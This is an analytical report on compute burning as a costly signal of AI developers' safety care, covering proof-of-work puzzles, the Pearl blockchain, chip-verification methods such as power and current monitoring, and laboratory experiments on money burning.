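In the last row, chips are so scarce that the careful developer never got all it wanted. Because it values safety work more highly, it has more good uses for each unit and loses 38% more than the careless developer. With approval worth 1 to safe developers and 0.7 to unsafe ones, separation required an unsafe developer's loss to be at least 70% of a safe one's. Here it is 72%, just above that threshold. Other numbers would give other results, but a shortage that limits every developer to the same number of chips makes burning a worse signal of care.

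### How burning compute differs from burning cash

Burning cash instead of compute might disrupt the largest developers' work less. In *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?*, Hutcheson concludes from Anthropic's expansion that a lack of finance is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to leading developers getting more compute. If they can raise money faster than they can obtain chips, losing chips slows their research more than losing the same value in cash.

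A regulator might welcome the delay if the chips would otherwise have trained a more dangerous model. But the developer may also cut its safety work. In the second row of the table, the careful developer responds to the burn by spending less compute on both performance and safety, and its chance of causing a disaster rises from 10.3% to 11.7%. This example assumes that more capable models are no harder to make safe. Jensen and colleagues find that if safety becomes much harder as performance rises, more expensive compute makes a disaster less likely, because developers cut performance more than safety. When safety and performance both grow with the square root of compute, this happens once a 1% rise in performance reduces the odds of avoiding a disaster by more than 1%.

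The regulator could require that the burned hours come from training and not from safety testing. Casper and colleagues suggest a similar exemption for compute thresholds, which would let developers leave out work done only to reduce risks to society if they gave a justification that auditors could check. An exemption is harder to enforce for a burn, because a developer can idle its training chips and move the training to the chips it had been using for safety tests.

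Rivals gain ground while a developer's chips are idle. If the developer was well ahead, the race becomes closer, and in the model close races lead developers to compromise on safety when safety and performance trade off strongly. If it was behind, the leader's advantage grows, which may leave the leader more compute for safety. Even a burn by the more careful of two developers can make a disaster less likely. Jensen and colleagues find that for many values of the model's parameters, cheap compute improves safety more when the careless developer gets it, because that developer then feels less pressure to compromise, while the careful one compromises less when it falls behind. They got these results by solving the model for many sets of parameter values, not by a general proof. Jensen's summary, *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, concludes that changing the price of compute alone is not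 an especially promising way to improve safety.

Burning compute also harms people outside the industry through its carbon emissions. Under the earlier assumptions, running useless calculations on 100,000 chips for 30 days would use about 100 gigawatt-hours of electricity. Gas plants that emit 0.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour would release about 40,000 tonnes to supply it. The $3.5 billion burn would emit about 650,000 tonnes. For comparison, Better Data Center Project's *How AI is powered* (2026) estimates that Anthropic could be responsible for 32 million tonnes in 2028. Leaving the chips idle would avoid nearly all of the emissions from either burn.

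Idling chips leaves other users of compute with fewer to rent if the developer would otherwise have rented them out or if it rents replacements. Parekh cites a JPMorgan estimate that manufacturers would ship 16.3 million AI chips in 2026. Withdrawing 100,000 of them would hardly affect prices, but withdrawing 1.6 million, about a tenth, probably would. The effect of destroying chips would fade quickly because the world's AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. At that pace, any fixed set of chips falls to less than a third of its former share of capacity within a year.

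## Proving that the computation was done

A developer that runs useless calculations can give the regulator answers that nobody could have found without a lot of computing. Such an answer is called a proof of work, and checking it takes little computing. Leaving chips idle produces nothing that the regulator can check.

Destroying money is easier to prove than burning compute. A cryptocurrency holder can send coins to an address that has no key, so nobody can spend them. A public ledger records how much the sender destroyed and when, which cryptocurrency users call proof of burn. The address must be one that plainly did not come from a key, such as a long row of identical characters, because otherwise the sender might secretly have kept the key. The sender may still recover some of its money if the burn makes the remaining coins more valuable. If they are together worth as much as all the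 coins were before, a developer that owns a tenth of them recovers a tenth of what it burned. Compute has no such ledger, so the regulator has to rely on what the chips produce.

### Puzzles made of hashes

*Proofs of Useful Work from Arbitrary Matrix Multiplication* (Komargodski, Schen and Weinstein, 2025) traces the idea to Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor, who proposed in 1992 that anyone sending an email should first have to compute a moderately hard function, to discourage spam. Adam Back's Hashcash, from 1997, is a simple version. It uses a hash function, which turns any input into a string of bits that looks random. The verifier sends a random challenge, and the prover hashes it together with one number after another until the result starts with *k* zeros.

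Each try succeeds with probability 1/2^*k*, so the prover needs about 2^*k* tries on average, while the verifier needs only one hash to check the answer. The prover needs about 1.1 trillion tries when *k* = 40. The method assumes nobody can do better than trial and error. The prover cannot start before receiving the challenge. Bitcoin uses the same kind of puzzle to decide who adds the next block of transactions to its ledger. It adjusts the difficulty so someone succeeds about every ten minutes.

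A single solution is a poor measure of effort, because a prover has almost a 10% chance of finishing with less than a tenth of the expected work. A regulator could reduce the effect of luck by asking for solutions to many easier puzzles. With 10,000 solutions, the total work would usually be within about 2% of what the regulator expected.

A bigger problem is that Bitcoin miners use specialised chips that do nothing but hash. According to *The Economics of Proof-of-Useful-Work* (Pass, 2026), these are 100 to 1,000 times more energy-efficient at Bitcoin's puzzle than GPUs, the chips most AI developers use. On the earlier assumptions, running 100,000 AI chips for 30 days takes about $7 million of electricity. If the regulator asked for as many hashes as those chips could compute in that time, the developer could rent mining machines and produce them with $7,000 to $70,000 of electricity, while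 all its AI chips kept serving customers. The regulator therefore needs a puzzle that AI chips solve about as cheaply as any other hardware does.

### A puzzle for AI chips

AI chips are built to multiply matrices, which are large grids of numbers. A regulator could use this as follows:

1. The developer commits a set of chips to the burn.
2. The regulator publishes a random number, called a seed. A public program expands the seed into two matrices of whole numbers, *A* and *B*, each with *n* rows and *n* columns.
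3. The developer computes the product *C* = *AB* and sends it to the regulator.
4. The regulator checks *C* without repeating the multiplication.

Each of the *n*² entries of *C* takes *n* multiplications and about as many additions, so the developer performs about 2*n*³ operations. For *n* = 16,384, this is 8.8 trillion.

The regulator can check the answer with a test that the computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds devised in the 1970s. The regulator picks a random column *r* of *n* zeros and ones, multiplies *B* by *r*, multiplies *A* by the result, and compares the final product with *C* times *r*. Multiplying a matrix by a column takes about 2*n*² operations, so the three multiplications take 1.6 billion operations, about 5,500 times fewer than the developer needed.

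If *C* is correct, the two results always agree. If it is not, they differ at least half the time. Take a tiny example in which *A* has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and *B* has the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The correct product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the developer sends 51 instead of 50:

| Random column *r* | *A* times (*B* times *r*) | *C* times *r* | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | missed |
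| (1, 0) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | missed |
| (0, 1) | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | caught |
| (1, 1) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | caught |

The wrong entry is in the second column, so the regulator catches it whenever the second digit of *r* is 1. Several errors in the same row can cancel out for some choices of *r*. But switching the digit for any one of those errors stops them from cancelling, so at most half of all choices miss them. Each repetition with a new *r* halves the chance of missing an error. After 20 repetitions, that chance is below one in a million, and the regulator has still done less than 1/270 as much work as the developer.

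One product uses very little compute. A chip that performs a quadrillion operations a second finishes one in 9 milliseconds, so 100,000 such chips would complete about 29 trillion in 30 days. Running the test once on each product would occupy only about 18 chips for the month. Sending the answers would be much harder because each takes up about a gigabyte. The developer could instead send a short hash that commits it to all its answers. The regulator would then choose 1,000 products at random, and the developer would recompute them and send those answers in full. If the developer had skipped 1% of the products, it would have about a 1 in 23,000 chance of escaping detection.

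The regulator has to generate the matrices itself, at random. A developer that chose them could fill them with zeros or reuse a product it already knew. Requiring the matrices to look random would not be enough, because a developer could build random-looking matrices with a secret key that lets it multiply them in time nearly proportional to the number of entries. Komargodski and colleagues cite two recent papers on such matrices, one by Vaikuntanathan and Zamir and one by Braverman and Newman.

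A developer might also know a better method of multiplying any two matrices. Mathematicians have found methods that need far fewer than 2*n*³ operations when *n* is enormous, but Komargodski and colleagues consider them unlikely to be practical on any hardware. A developer that secretly found a practical one would burn less compute than the regulator thought.

### Proofs that come with useful work

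Dwork and Naor had hoped for a puzzle whose solution would serve another purpose. Komargodski and colleagues designed one for matrix multiplication. The prover, called a miner on a blockchain, chooses two matrices it would multiply anyway and gets a chance at a valid proof with little extra computation.

In the first version of the scheme, which fails, the miner adds random noise to *A* and *B*, multiplies the noisy matrices and hashes the result. A hash below a target counts as a proof. The noise depends on a fresh seed and on the matrices, so the miner cannot prepare for it. But a miner that wants the true product of *A* and *B* must then remove the noise, which takes two more multiplications of the same size. A miner that wants only the proof can skip them and do a third of the work.

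Removing the noise takes much less computation if each noise matrix is the product of a tall, narrow matrix and a short, wide one. With *n* = 16,384 and a narrow side of 128, making and removing the noise takes about 5% as many operations as the main product. But a miner could also use this structure to cheat. If it chose matrices full of zeros, it would only have to multiply the noise, which would take less than 1% of the full work.

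The solution is to hash the intermediate results instead of the final one. A computer can multiply matrices by cutting them into blocks and adding up the products of the blocks. In this example, blocks of 128 by 128 give about 2.1 million intermediate results. Each depends on two blocks that look random because of the noise, even if *A* and *B* contain only zeros. In a later paper with the same title, Komargodski and Weinstein (2026) suggest hashing each intermediate result separately, so that each works like a lottery ticket. They conjecture, but have not proved, that nobody can compute these results much faster than by doing the whole multiplication.

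This is an advantage for a blockchain but a serious problem for a regulator. A developer could go on serving its customers, collect proofs from the same calculations, and present them as evidence of a burn. Pass uses an overhead of 30% as an illustration. At that overhead, 130 chips can produce as many proofs as 100 chips that only mine, and as much useful output as 100 chips that only serve customers. A developer could fake a burn of 100,000 chips for 30 days by running 130,000. At $3 per chip-hour, the extra 30,000 chips would cost $65 million, while a real burn would cost $216 million. With an overhead of 5%, the fake would cost about $11 million.

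If the regulator draws the matrices at random, the developer can't commit the fraud, because its customers have no use for the product of two random matrices. The regulator then doesn't need the noise and can use the simpler puzzle with Freivalds' test.

### The Pearl network

Omri Weinstein, one of the designers, is chief executive of Pearl, a blockchain built on this design. In Together AI's announcement of a partnership with Pearl, he promises that every GPU cycle spent on AI can also produce Pearl's coin "at no additional cost". But miners choose their own matrices, and *The Usefulness Gap in Proof-of-Useful-Work* (Basu, 2026) finds that most miners seem to choose random ones.

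Basu estimates that the network, which ran day and night, was doing as much work as 320,000 RTX 3090s, gaming cards from 2020, and drawing 112 megawatts. Based on the speeds Basu lists for different cards, about 40,000 H100s could have done the same work. That is 40% as many chips as in the 100,000-chip burn from the earlier examples.

The preprint says that all this produced "zero useful AI computation". The evidence for that comes from several places:

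- Basu wrote a mining program that multiplied only random matrices, and a mining pool accepted 44 of its proofs.
- Pearl's own reference program fills its matrices with random numbers.
- The most popular mining program contains no recognisable text from AI software. While running, it used about 3 gigabytes of memory, where Basu would expect a language model to need at least 16.
- All 8,012 machines that Basu examined in one pool had hardware that could have run AI models.

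This is good evidence that most of the work was useless, but "zero" is too strong. The pool accounted for only about a fifth of the network, and programmers can remove or disguise the text in a program. Philpot (2026) and Basu also disagree about Together AI, which offered a language model at a 25% discount funded by Pearl coins. Philpot's *Pearl (PRL)*, an article for the mining trade, treats this as real AI work that also produces proofs. Basu counters that Together AI's chips run the model separately from the mining network. Philpot agrees that the overwhelming majority of the mining had no paying customer, but considers the design sound.

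Pearl does not appear to have replied to the study directly. Pass's paper, which he wrote while consulting for the company, comes closest to giving its side. In his model, with an overhead of 30%, every miner also serves customers unless the coins paid to miners are worth more than 3.3 times what customers spend on AI. Pass assumes that every miner can find customers at the market price, but he acknowledges that real miners would have to find their own. The owner of a few gaming cards has little chance of doing so. A leading AI developer already has customers, so it can do useful work and collect proofs at the same time much more easily than most Pearl miners can.

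A regulator could not rule this out by checking whether the matrices look random. Basu finds that the random matrices have a different distribution of values from a real model's weights, but that a miner could roughly imitate the real distribution with almost no extra work. A developer faking a burn would do the opposite and try to make useful matrices look random. The hidden-shortcut matrices show that matrices can look random without being so, which makes a random appearance weak evidence that they are.

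The developer could also sell the coins, whereas it would earn nothing from solving a puzzle set by the regulator. At June prices, Pearl paid its miners about $1.63 million a day, slightly more than Basu's estimate of what they spent renting chips. A developer that joined with 100,000 H100s would have done about 70% of the network's work. If its sales had not depressed the price, it would have earned up to $35 million in 30 days, recovering about a sixth of a $216 million burn.

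### The effect on other users of chips

Pearl's miners also made chips more expensive for other people. Basu reports that budget GPU prices on the rental marketplace vast.ai rose by 38% on average after the popular mining program came out on 15 May, and the share of these GPUs in use rose from 57% to 94%. The price of H100s and H200s rose by 15% over the same period. Basu attributes that 15% to general demand for AI, and the remaining 23 percentage points of the budget GPU increase to Pearl.

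That estimate is rough. People also mined Pearl on H100s and H200s, which according to Philpot were the only chips the official pool accepted. If mining raised the price of those chips too, 23 points is too low. It could also be too high, because demand for budget cards may have grown faster for unrelated reasons. Basu also dates the start of the network to about March and links it to an early rise in the use of RTX 3090s. But according to Philpot the network launched on 27 April, so Pearl's miners cannot have caused the earlier part of that rise.

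The timing in May is more persuasive, because the price of an RTX 3090 had been stable for six months and then rose sharply within two weeks of the program's release. Basu puts the increase at 90% in one passage and 31% in a table, so its size is unclear. A large burn on rented chips could similarly raise prices for researchers with small budgets.

### What a valid proof leaves open

A correct answer to the regulator's puzzle shows that someone multiplied the matrices after the seed came out, but not whose chips did it. Basu's program produced valid proofs on both Nvidia and AMD chips, and Basu also ran the calculation on an ordinary server processor and an Apple computer. A developer could name its best chips in the first step and then pay someone else to do the work.

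A developer that outsourced the work to rented RTX 3090s would still lose money, but less than the regulator thinks. By Basu's figures, eight of these cards at $0.20 an hour each do about as much of Pearl's work as one H100. They would cost $1.60 an hour, while the developer's own chip is worth $3 an hour, so a burn that looked like $216 million would cost about $115 million. The developer would need 800,000 of the cards, more than twice Basu's estimate for the whole network, and renting that many would push up the price. A smaller burn would be easier to outsource.

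The puzzle can be passed on to other hardware because mining Pearl takes little memory and no fast connections between chips. Philpot quotes a GPU salesman who calls it "a great way to use up equipment" that cannot train large AI models. The regulator could make the puzzle harder to pass on by using matrices too large for one chip, so that many chips would have to work together to multiply them within a short deadline. This would exclude scattered gaming cards, but not another company's data centre.

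The answer to the puzzle does not show what the chips would otherwise have done. A developer that interrupts a training run to solve the puzzle sends the regulator the same proof as one that solves it on chips it had no other use for.

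## Proving that the compute was really forgone

A correct answer to a regulator's puzzle shows that somebody did some work. To verify a burn, the regulator also needs to establish that the chips did nothing useful and that no other chips made up the loss. It therefore has to find out how many chips the developer has, what each of them ran, and whether the developer really lost anything by giving some up.

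Researchers who study AI treaties have worked on counting chips and checking what they run. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) divide the search for secret work into finding undeclared uses of known chips and finding undeclared chips. They point out that such a scheme is about as strong as its weakest part, because a cheat will go where detection is least likely. Inspectors for most treaties would mainly look for secret training of large models, but a regulator checking a burn has to rule out all useful work, including inference (running a finished model for its users).

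| Method | What it can establish | Access it needs | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registry and inspections | Declared chips exist and are where they should be | Buildings and serial numbers | Inspections exist, a full registry does not |
| Compute accounting | Declared work fills the available chip time | Detailed usage records | Proposed |
| Re-running a sample | Declared work really happened | Code, data and often the model itself | Proposed |
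| Hardware that signs records | What a chip did, or that it was idle | Special hardware on every chip | Some parts exist, the full system does not |
| Power and current sensors | Whether a chip's activity fits the declaration | Power cables | Tested on single chips |
| Witnessed destruction | A chip will never work again | The chips themselves | Needs no new technology |

### Counting the chips

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) think governments could set up a registry of chips, their owners and their locations in under a year. Inspectors would then visit data centres and check a random sample of serial numbers. New chips are fairly easy to track because fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced ones. The millions of chips already in use are harder to track because nobody had recorded them centrally. Scher and Thiergart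 would rather follow chips from the factory than search for secret data centres, although a search may work for sites with more than 50,000 chips.

Inspectors also have to check that the equipment is real. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) rates on-site inspections as highly effective but costly and invasive. It describes a 2026 US indictment alleging that three men linked to the server maker Super Micro showed inspectors non-working replicas with serial-number stickers in place of servers that had already gone to China. Replicas would be even harder to spot in a burn, where nobody expects the chips to be running, so inspectors would have to switch some chips on. If 5% were fakes, testing 59 chips at random would give a 95% chance of finding at least one.

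Between visits, nearby trusted servers could check a chip's location by timing its replies, since a distant chip cannot reply as fast as a close one. Avellar and Grunewald consider this effective and not invasive, but nobody yet uses it to enforce export controls.

Sampling declared chips cannot detect undeclared ones. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* adds that developers can get around some checks by renting capacity in other countries. Avellar and Grunewald suggest auditing how much computing power cloud companies supply to each customer, another method that nobody uses yet for this purpose.

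A developer that rents replacement compute at the market price still bears the loss. The regulator should worry more about replacements that cost the developer nothing extra, such as chips it was keeping in reserve or capacity that a business partner lends it as a favour.

### Accounting for the rest of the fleet

Suppose a developer has a million chips and says it will idle 100,000 of them for 30 days, the $216 million burn from the earlier examples. The fleet has 720 million chip-hours in that time, and 72 million of them are supposed to go unused. In compute accounting, the developer declares what it did with the other 648 million, and the regulator checks that the declared work would have taken about that many chip-hours.

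Proving that compute was forgone is difficult because chips' utilisation, the share of theoretical peak performance they achieve, varies so much. Baker and colleagues report that it ranges from below 1% to about 90%. If the developer's chips normally run at 40%, the 900,000 still working could do the whole fleet's former work by running at 44.4%. If that improvement was coming anyway, the developer has still lost compute, because the idle chips would have improved too. But if the developer had spare capacity, the burn hardly reduced the work it got done. The regulator therefore needs accounts from before the burn as well as during it.

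Baker and colleagues suggest, among other things, assuming that all declared work ran about as efficiently as possible, so that any slack shows up as unexplained hours. But an honest developer with inefficient software would also have hours it cannot explain.

The regulator must also know that the declarations are true. It could pick parts of the declared work at random, repeat them on machines it trusts and compare the results. To do this, it would need the developer's code and data, and often the model, which are among the developer's most valuable secrets. Scher and Thiergart describe a data centre that both sides trust and that reports only whether the results match. A match would show that the work happened, but not that the chips did nothing else.

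None of this is necessary for the idle chips if the developer cuts their power. Scher and Thiergart mention switching chips off as a trivial way to prove that nobody is misusing them, but set it aside because it would waste so much valuable capacity, which is the purpose of a burn. One of the methods they find most promising is to limit how fast small groups of chips can exchange data with the outside world. This is of little use in a burn because it prevents large training runs but deliberately lets the chips keep answering users' questions.

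### Hardware that signs its own records

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a second, simpler processor that can inspect all the data going in and out. This processor would sign receipts for the work the chip did. It could combine receipts from many chips into a short statement, for example that a cluster did no AI work in a given month, without revealing anything else. It could also certify that a chip was idle or offline.

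Such hardware could keep a developer from restarting its idle chips early. In Petrie and colleagues' design, owners can bind their chips to a rule that they cannot lift for a fixed period. A 30-day ban on computation would commit the developer to the whole burn from the start.

Nobody has built the full system. Some AI chips already encrypt data while they process it and can prove which software they are running, but the tamper-proof case has to withstand wealthy owners with physical access to the chip. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists both tamper resistance and privacy as open problems. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) sketches a way to count operations across many chips, and notes that the count must also cover data that enters from outside, since other chips may have done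 work to produce it. According to the UN Scientific Advisory Board, expert estimates for hardware that rival states could rely on range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility". Signed records would also cover only the chips that have the hardware, so work done on an older, undeclared chip would not appear in them.

### What a power meter can rule out

Regulators could add outside sensors to existing data centres without seeing any code. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) calculates how much hidden work even a perfect power meter could miss on an Nvidia A100, an older AI chip. Energy use is a poor guide to the amount of computation, because some operations in the paper's measurements used up to 25 times as much energy as others. The table gives the most hidden work that the regulator could not rule out, as a share of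 the chip's peak capacity. Each row keeps the conditions of the rows above it.

| What the regulator knows or assumes | Hidden work it cannot exclude |
|---|---|
| Total energy use, and the number format of the declared work | 116% |
| The energy cost of the declared work, from re-running it | 34% |
| Hidden work costs at least as much energy as the AI work they measured | 7.1% |
| The chip was warm and in use throughout | 5.9% |

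The top figure exceeds 100% because hidden work may use a faster number format than declared work. These figures are worst cases, and the most that Kimpson and colleagues actually hid was 41%. But the 34% figure depends on knowing the chip's clock speed. Outsiders have no proven way to check that speed, and re-running the declared work hardly helps without it.

These limits are for chips that are busy with declared work. There is less doubt about idle chips, but some remains. The idle A100 drew between 63 and 96 watts, depending on what it had just been doing. With an allowance for meter error, Kimpson and colleagues' formula implies that a chip reported as idle could be doing AI work at about 5% of its theoretical peak, which is 13% of the usual output of a chip that normally reaches 40% of its peak. Disconnecting the power would rule out any such work.

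### Detecting undeclared work from the current

Rapid changes in the current carry more information about a chip's workload than total energy use does. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a probe around the supply cable of one Nvidia H200 and recorded 23.4 hours of current, sampled about 200,000 times a second. The chip was sometimes idle, sometimes running inference and sometimes training a model, either openly or disguised in one of five ways.

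The detector learned only from recordings of declared work (inference and idling), with no examples of training. It scored each five-second stretch of current by how unusual it was compared with those recordings. Kimpson used separate recordings of declared work to set a threshold that 5% of them would exceed. The monitor moved forward one second at a time and raised an alarm when three of five consecutive stretches exceeded the threshold.

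On the test day, Kimpson hid 192 episodes of training within inference, lasting from about five seconds to four minutes. Four were cut off by the end of a recording. The monitor detected all of the other 188, with a median delay of 3 seconds, but that count includes 47 episodes that began when an alarm was already on. In separate recordings, the detector flagged at least 99.9% of the stretches that contained training, whatever the disguise.

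The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. Nearly all of that time was idling, and only 28 minutes were inference, so the rate for inference could be as high as six an hour. Even at one alarm per 8.8 hours, idling 100,000 chips for 30 days would produce over 8 million false alarms, so a regulator would need a stricter rule for raising alarms or a way to dismiss most of them automatically.

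Two earlier studies used detectors that learned from examples of training. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) also measured an H200's current from outside. Robi Rahman and Sabiha Tajdari used readings from the chips' own sensors, which an operator could falsify.

| Study | Main result | Detection of the hardest disguise |
|---|---|---|
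| Rahman and Tajdari | 98% average accuracy across 20 types of disguise | 43% |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | 97% accuracy in telling training, inference and other work apart | 48–88%, or at least 98% with an added rule |
| Kimpson | All 188 hidden episodes detected | Not tested |

The last column makes Kimpson's result less impressive, because the five disguises tested did not include the one that most often defeated the earlier detectors. A detector that learned from examples of training on the same H200 also caught all 188 episodes. The experiment therefore shows that a regulator can do without such examples, but not that omitting them makes detection more reliable.

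The other limits are just as important. Kimpson tested a single chip and a model with 168 million parameters, which is tiny by commercial standards. The test didn't include an operator who had studied the detector and adapted to it. The method also depends on a sound reference recording. When the reference left out idling, the monitor sounded an alarm for 99.97% of idle time, which would at least alert the regulator to the mistake. Other faults gave no warning. With one flawed reference, the monitor missed all 188 episodes and raised no alarms on declared work. Kimpson recommends that the regulator witness the recordings, spread them over several days and regularly test the monitor with known training.

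The approach has a clear advantage for a burn because it flags anything undeclared, not just training. When the chip ran ordinary non-AI calculations, the alarm was on 99.8% of the time. But a regulator would want a reference that contained only idling, and all of Kimpson's references included inference. The idle recordings were also the least reliable, because the current was so small that high-frequency noise may have swamped it.

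### Was anything really lost?

Sensors record what the chips did, but the developer's loss depends on what they would have done otherwise. To estimate that, the regulator needs ordinary business evidence, such as usage records from previous months, lease contracts and signs that customers were waiting for capacity. The regulator could also choose the chips and dates itself, at short notice, to stop the developer from offering old chips or periods of low demand.

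Large AI projects involve hundreds of people, and these employees may know more than the records show. An engineer would probably know if the chips used in a burn were due for retirement, or if the company had delayed a project to use the spare time later. Baker and colleagues regard whistleblower programmes and interviews as simple enough to start soon, but warn that it is unclear how well they would work, since that depends on how many people know about the deception and how loyal they are.

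### An error budget

None of these checks is perfect, and their errors add up. Take the developer with a million chips that idles 100,000 of them. The regulator might be left with the following gaps:

| Gap | Equivalent number of chips | Share of capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Undeclared chips held in reserve | 20,000 | 2.0% |
| Hidden work on the 100,000 idle chips | 13,000 | 1.3% |
| Unnoticed slack on the 900,000 working chips | 17,000 | 1.7% |
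| Total | 50,000 | 5.0% |

The figure for the idle chips comes from the A100 measurements, and the other two are assumptions. The slack figure is modest, as it corresponds to working chips reaching 40.8% of their peak when the regulator thinks they can reach only 40%. Watching the idle chips more closely would close the smallest of the three gaps.

If the checks can miss 5% of capacity, a developer that claims a 10% burn may have given up only half that compute. The checks would then prove a loss of only $108 million of the $216 million, and for a 5% burn they would not prove any loss.

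This is enough to make the signal fail in the earlier case, where approval is worth 1 to a safe developer and 0.7 to an unsafe one. Suppose the claimed burn costs an honest developer 1, the most it would pay. An unsafe developer that fakes half the burn loses only 0.5 to gain approval worth 0.7, so it will burn too. Deterring it would take a real loss of at least 0.7, but the claimed burn would then cost an honest developer 1.4, more than approval is worth to it. For the signal to work, the checks would have to miss no more than 3% of capacity.

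The regulator could instead ask for a shorter burn on more chips. Idling 20% of the fleet for 15 days uses up as many chip-hours as idling 10% for 30 days, but the reserve chips have half as long to make up the loss, and fewer working chips have slack to use. Hidden work on the idle chips could still recover 13% of the burn, because the amount of hidden work grows with the number of idle chips. The gaps then add up to about 61,000 chips out of 200,000, so the regulator can be sure of about 69% of the burn. Idling half the fleet for six days would raise this to about 81%, but the developer would find it much harder to serve its customers. No burn of this kind could get above 87% without closer checks on the idle chips.

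### The easiest burn to verify

Destroying chips avoids most of the monitoring. At the earlier prices, destroying about 4,100 chips costs as much as idling 100,000 for a month. Inspectors could have each chip solve a new matrix puzzle to show that it was genuine and working, then watch a machine crush it. They would need access to the 4,100 chips for a few days and would not have to see any code.

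Slack also matters less when the developer destroys chips. A chip it does not need this month could still earn money for years or be resold for a good price, so destroying it is a real loss. The regulator still has to estimate the size of that loss, since a chip near the end of its working life may be worth very little, and check that no supplier has secretly promised cheap replacements.

| Form of burning | What inspectors must confirm | How long they must watch | Main remaining doubt |
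|---|---|---|---|
| Useless calculations | The named chips did the work and nothing else | The whole burn | Other hardware may have done it |
| Idle chips | The power stayed off | The whole burn | Slack or reserves elsewhere |
| Destroyed chips | The chips worked and then were destroyed | Until the last chip is crushed | What the chips were worth |
| Capacity given to others | The recipient could use all of it | The agreed term | Secret favours in return |

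Destroying chips is the easiest form of forgoing compute to verify, followed by leaving them idle with the power disconnected. A recipient of donated compute will probably complain if it gets less than the developer promised, but it may keep quiet about anything it gives back. Although useless calculations are the only form that produces a mathematical proof, they are the hardest to verify because the developer can secretly do other work on a running chip, which is impossible on a chip without power.

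## Whether sacrifices have been believed

Even a burn that the regulator can verify achieves nothing if the regulator draws no conclusion from it. In the earlier case, approval is worth 1 to a safe developer and 0.7 to an unsafe one. The regulator approves every developer that burns 0.7, so only the safe one gains by burning. If the regulator approved only 60% of them, a safe developer would gain 0.6 on average and lose 0.7, so it would keep its compute. A developer burns compute to raise its chance of approval, and nobody can predict from theory how much that chance will rise when real people decide.

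Researchers have tested how students, members of the public, politicians and restaurant customers respond to costly signals. These experiments did not involve AI models, so they are only a rough guide. AI developers have also made sacrifices, which are more relevant but harder to interpret.

### Students burning money

De Haan and colleagues tested the model in which safety comes in degrees, with 220 people in a laboratory at the University of Amsterdam. The receiver guessed a number between 0 and 10 that only the sender knew. Before the guess, the sender sent a message from 0 to 10 and could also burn up to 100 points, and the receiver saw both. The receiver wanted to guess the true number, while the sender wanted a guess 1, 2 or 4 above it, which are biases of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 on the 0-to-1 scale used earlier. Each player started the round with 60 points and lost the square of the difference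 between the actual guess and the one they wanted.

Everyone played 45 rounds with changing partners and could look up recent results, so they had a chance to learn. The table covers the last 20 rounds, with 60 people at each bias level.

| Bias | Senders below 2.5 that burned | Senders above 7.5 that burned | Senders above 7.5 that burned over 10 points | Correlation between true number and guess | Correlation in theory, with words alone |
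|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 31% | 0% | 0.93 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 19% | 38% | 9% | 0.68 | 0.53 |
| 4 | 14% | 42% | 14% | 0.30 | 0 |

Senders burned something in about 12% of rounds at a bias of 1, 30% at a bias of 2 and 27% at a bias of 4, counting each quarter of the scale equally. Burning became more common as interests diverged from a bias of 1 to 2, but not from 2 to 4. Senders with high numbers did burn larger sums as the bias grew, but far less than full revelation requires. At a bias of 1, a sender with the number 10 would have had to burn 20 points to reveal it, and nobody burned more than 5.

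Receivers trusted senders more when the senders burned money, and those senders did exaggerate less. At a bias of 1, senders who sent a message above 9 without burning anything exaggerated by about 1.6, and receivers marked their messages down by about 1.5. Exaggeration fell by 0.54 per point burned, and the markdown fell by 0.52. At a bias of 4, exaggeration fell by only 0.15 per point burned and the markdown by 0.09, so receivers' trust rose less than the drop in exaggeration justified.

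These averages help explain who burned. Suppose a sender claims 10 at a bias of 1. The receiver guesses about 8.5 if the sender burns nothing and about 9 if it burns 1 point. A sender whose true number is 10 wants a guess of 11, so burning the point cuts its loss by 2.4, from 6.5 to 4.1. A sender whose true number is 8 wants a guess of 9, which is already close to 8.5, so burning the point cuts its loss by only 0.3. Only senders with numbers above about 8.7 gain more than the point they burn. In the base case, unsafe developers want approval as much as safe ones do, so safe developers don't gain more from burning.

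Senders above 7.5 that burned also ended up with slightly more points than those that did not: 56.3 against 55.7 at a bias of 1, 39.8 against 35.8 at a bias of 2, and 7.9 against 5.5 at a bias of 4. Only the last difference is significant at the 5% level. In every other part of the scale, senders that burned did worse on average.

The treatment with a bias of 4 is closest to the regulator's problem, because words alone should then convey nothing. Even with burning, receivers learned little. Their guesses missed the true number by 2.45 on average, compared with 2.51 if they had learned nothing. Full revelation would have required the sender to burn 80 points when the true number was 10, more than the 60 it received for the round.

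Words worked better than theory predicts, especially at a bias of 1. De Haan and colleagues attribute this to a dislike of lying, and a model that includes this dislike fits their data best. The estimated dislike was weaker when the bias was 2 or 4. A regulator should hesitate to rely on a company with billions of dollars at stake being as reluctant to lie.

Senders understood burning but did little of it when they could also send messages. Another 40 people played with a bias of 1, and for the first 20 rounds senders could communicate only by burning. They burned about 1 point for each point of the true number, half the rate theory predicts, and conveyed information this way. Once they could also send messages, the rate fell to about 0.1 over the next ten rounds and 0.02 after that. De Haan and his co-authors call costly signals "a measure of last resort".

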